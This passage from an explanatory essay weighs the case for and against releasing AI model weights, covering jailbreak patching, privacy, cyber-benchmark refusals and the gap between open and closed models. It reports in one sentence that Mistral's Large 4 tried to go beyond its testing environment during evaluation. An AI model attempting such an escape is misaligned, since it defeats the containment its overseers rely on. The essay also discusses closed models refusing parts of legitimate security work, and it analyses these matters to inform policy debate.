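The case against releasing weights is that the developer loses control over the copies. When the provider of a closed model learns of a new jailbreak, it can update its classifiers for every user at once. The developer of an open model can publish a better version, but the old copies stay in use. The same problem applies to flaws in general because no one can recall every copy, according to the International AI Safety Report, as quoted by O'Brien and colleagues. Mistral acknowledges that Large 4 could make real attacks easier, according to News.at. Mistral's vice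 president of science told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment, which the company expected and prevented, Cybernews reports. After release, each self-hoster must contain the model alone.

Supporters of releasing weights argue first that it allows outside scrutiny. Most of the independent evidence on probes exists because researchers could download Llama, Mistral or Qwen models and read their hidden states. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's tests on Claude or Google's on Gemini.

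They also point to privacy. A closed service must process its customers' conversations to moderate them, so it has access to what they write. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends the model for privacy-aware uses such as document analysis and personal assistants. A hospital could run the model and a guard on its own machines, and so moderate conversations without sending records to another company.

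The third argument is control. According to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, Mistral says that Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the work. Security staff often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, and a closed model's filter may block that step. The comparison is weak evidence about ability, since the closed models mostly declined to try. It also supports the case for closed weights, because the same refusals would hinder attackers, and only a provider that knows its customers can make exceptions for some of them.

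Control of the weights also includes continued access to the model, because no government can switch off a copy that a company already holds. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, iXBT reports. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that restricting foreign open models would not work and that American policy should make it easier for American companies to compete, according to The Indian Express.

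Much of the disagreement is about what a release should be compared with. OpenAI's gpt-oss added little compared with the open models already available, and Meta made the same argument for Muse Glimmer. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small additions could add up to a large one without any single release failing the test. A fixed limit avoids this problem, and OpenAI also applied one when it asked whether gpt-oss could reach High.

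Keeping weights closed may also only delay the point at which people can get a model's abilities without enforceable filters. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 that open models trail closed ones by six to twelve months. If that gap persists, a provider's filters can restrict access to a given ability for about a year at most before an open model offers something similar. The delay is still useful if others use it to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that the next open model will be able to find.
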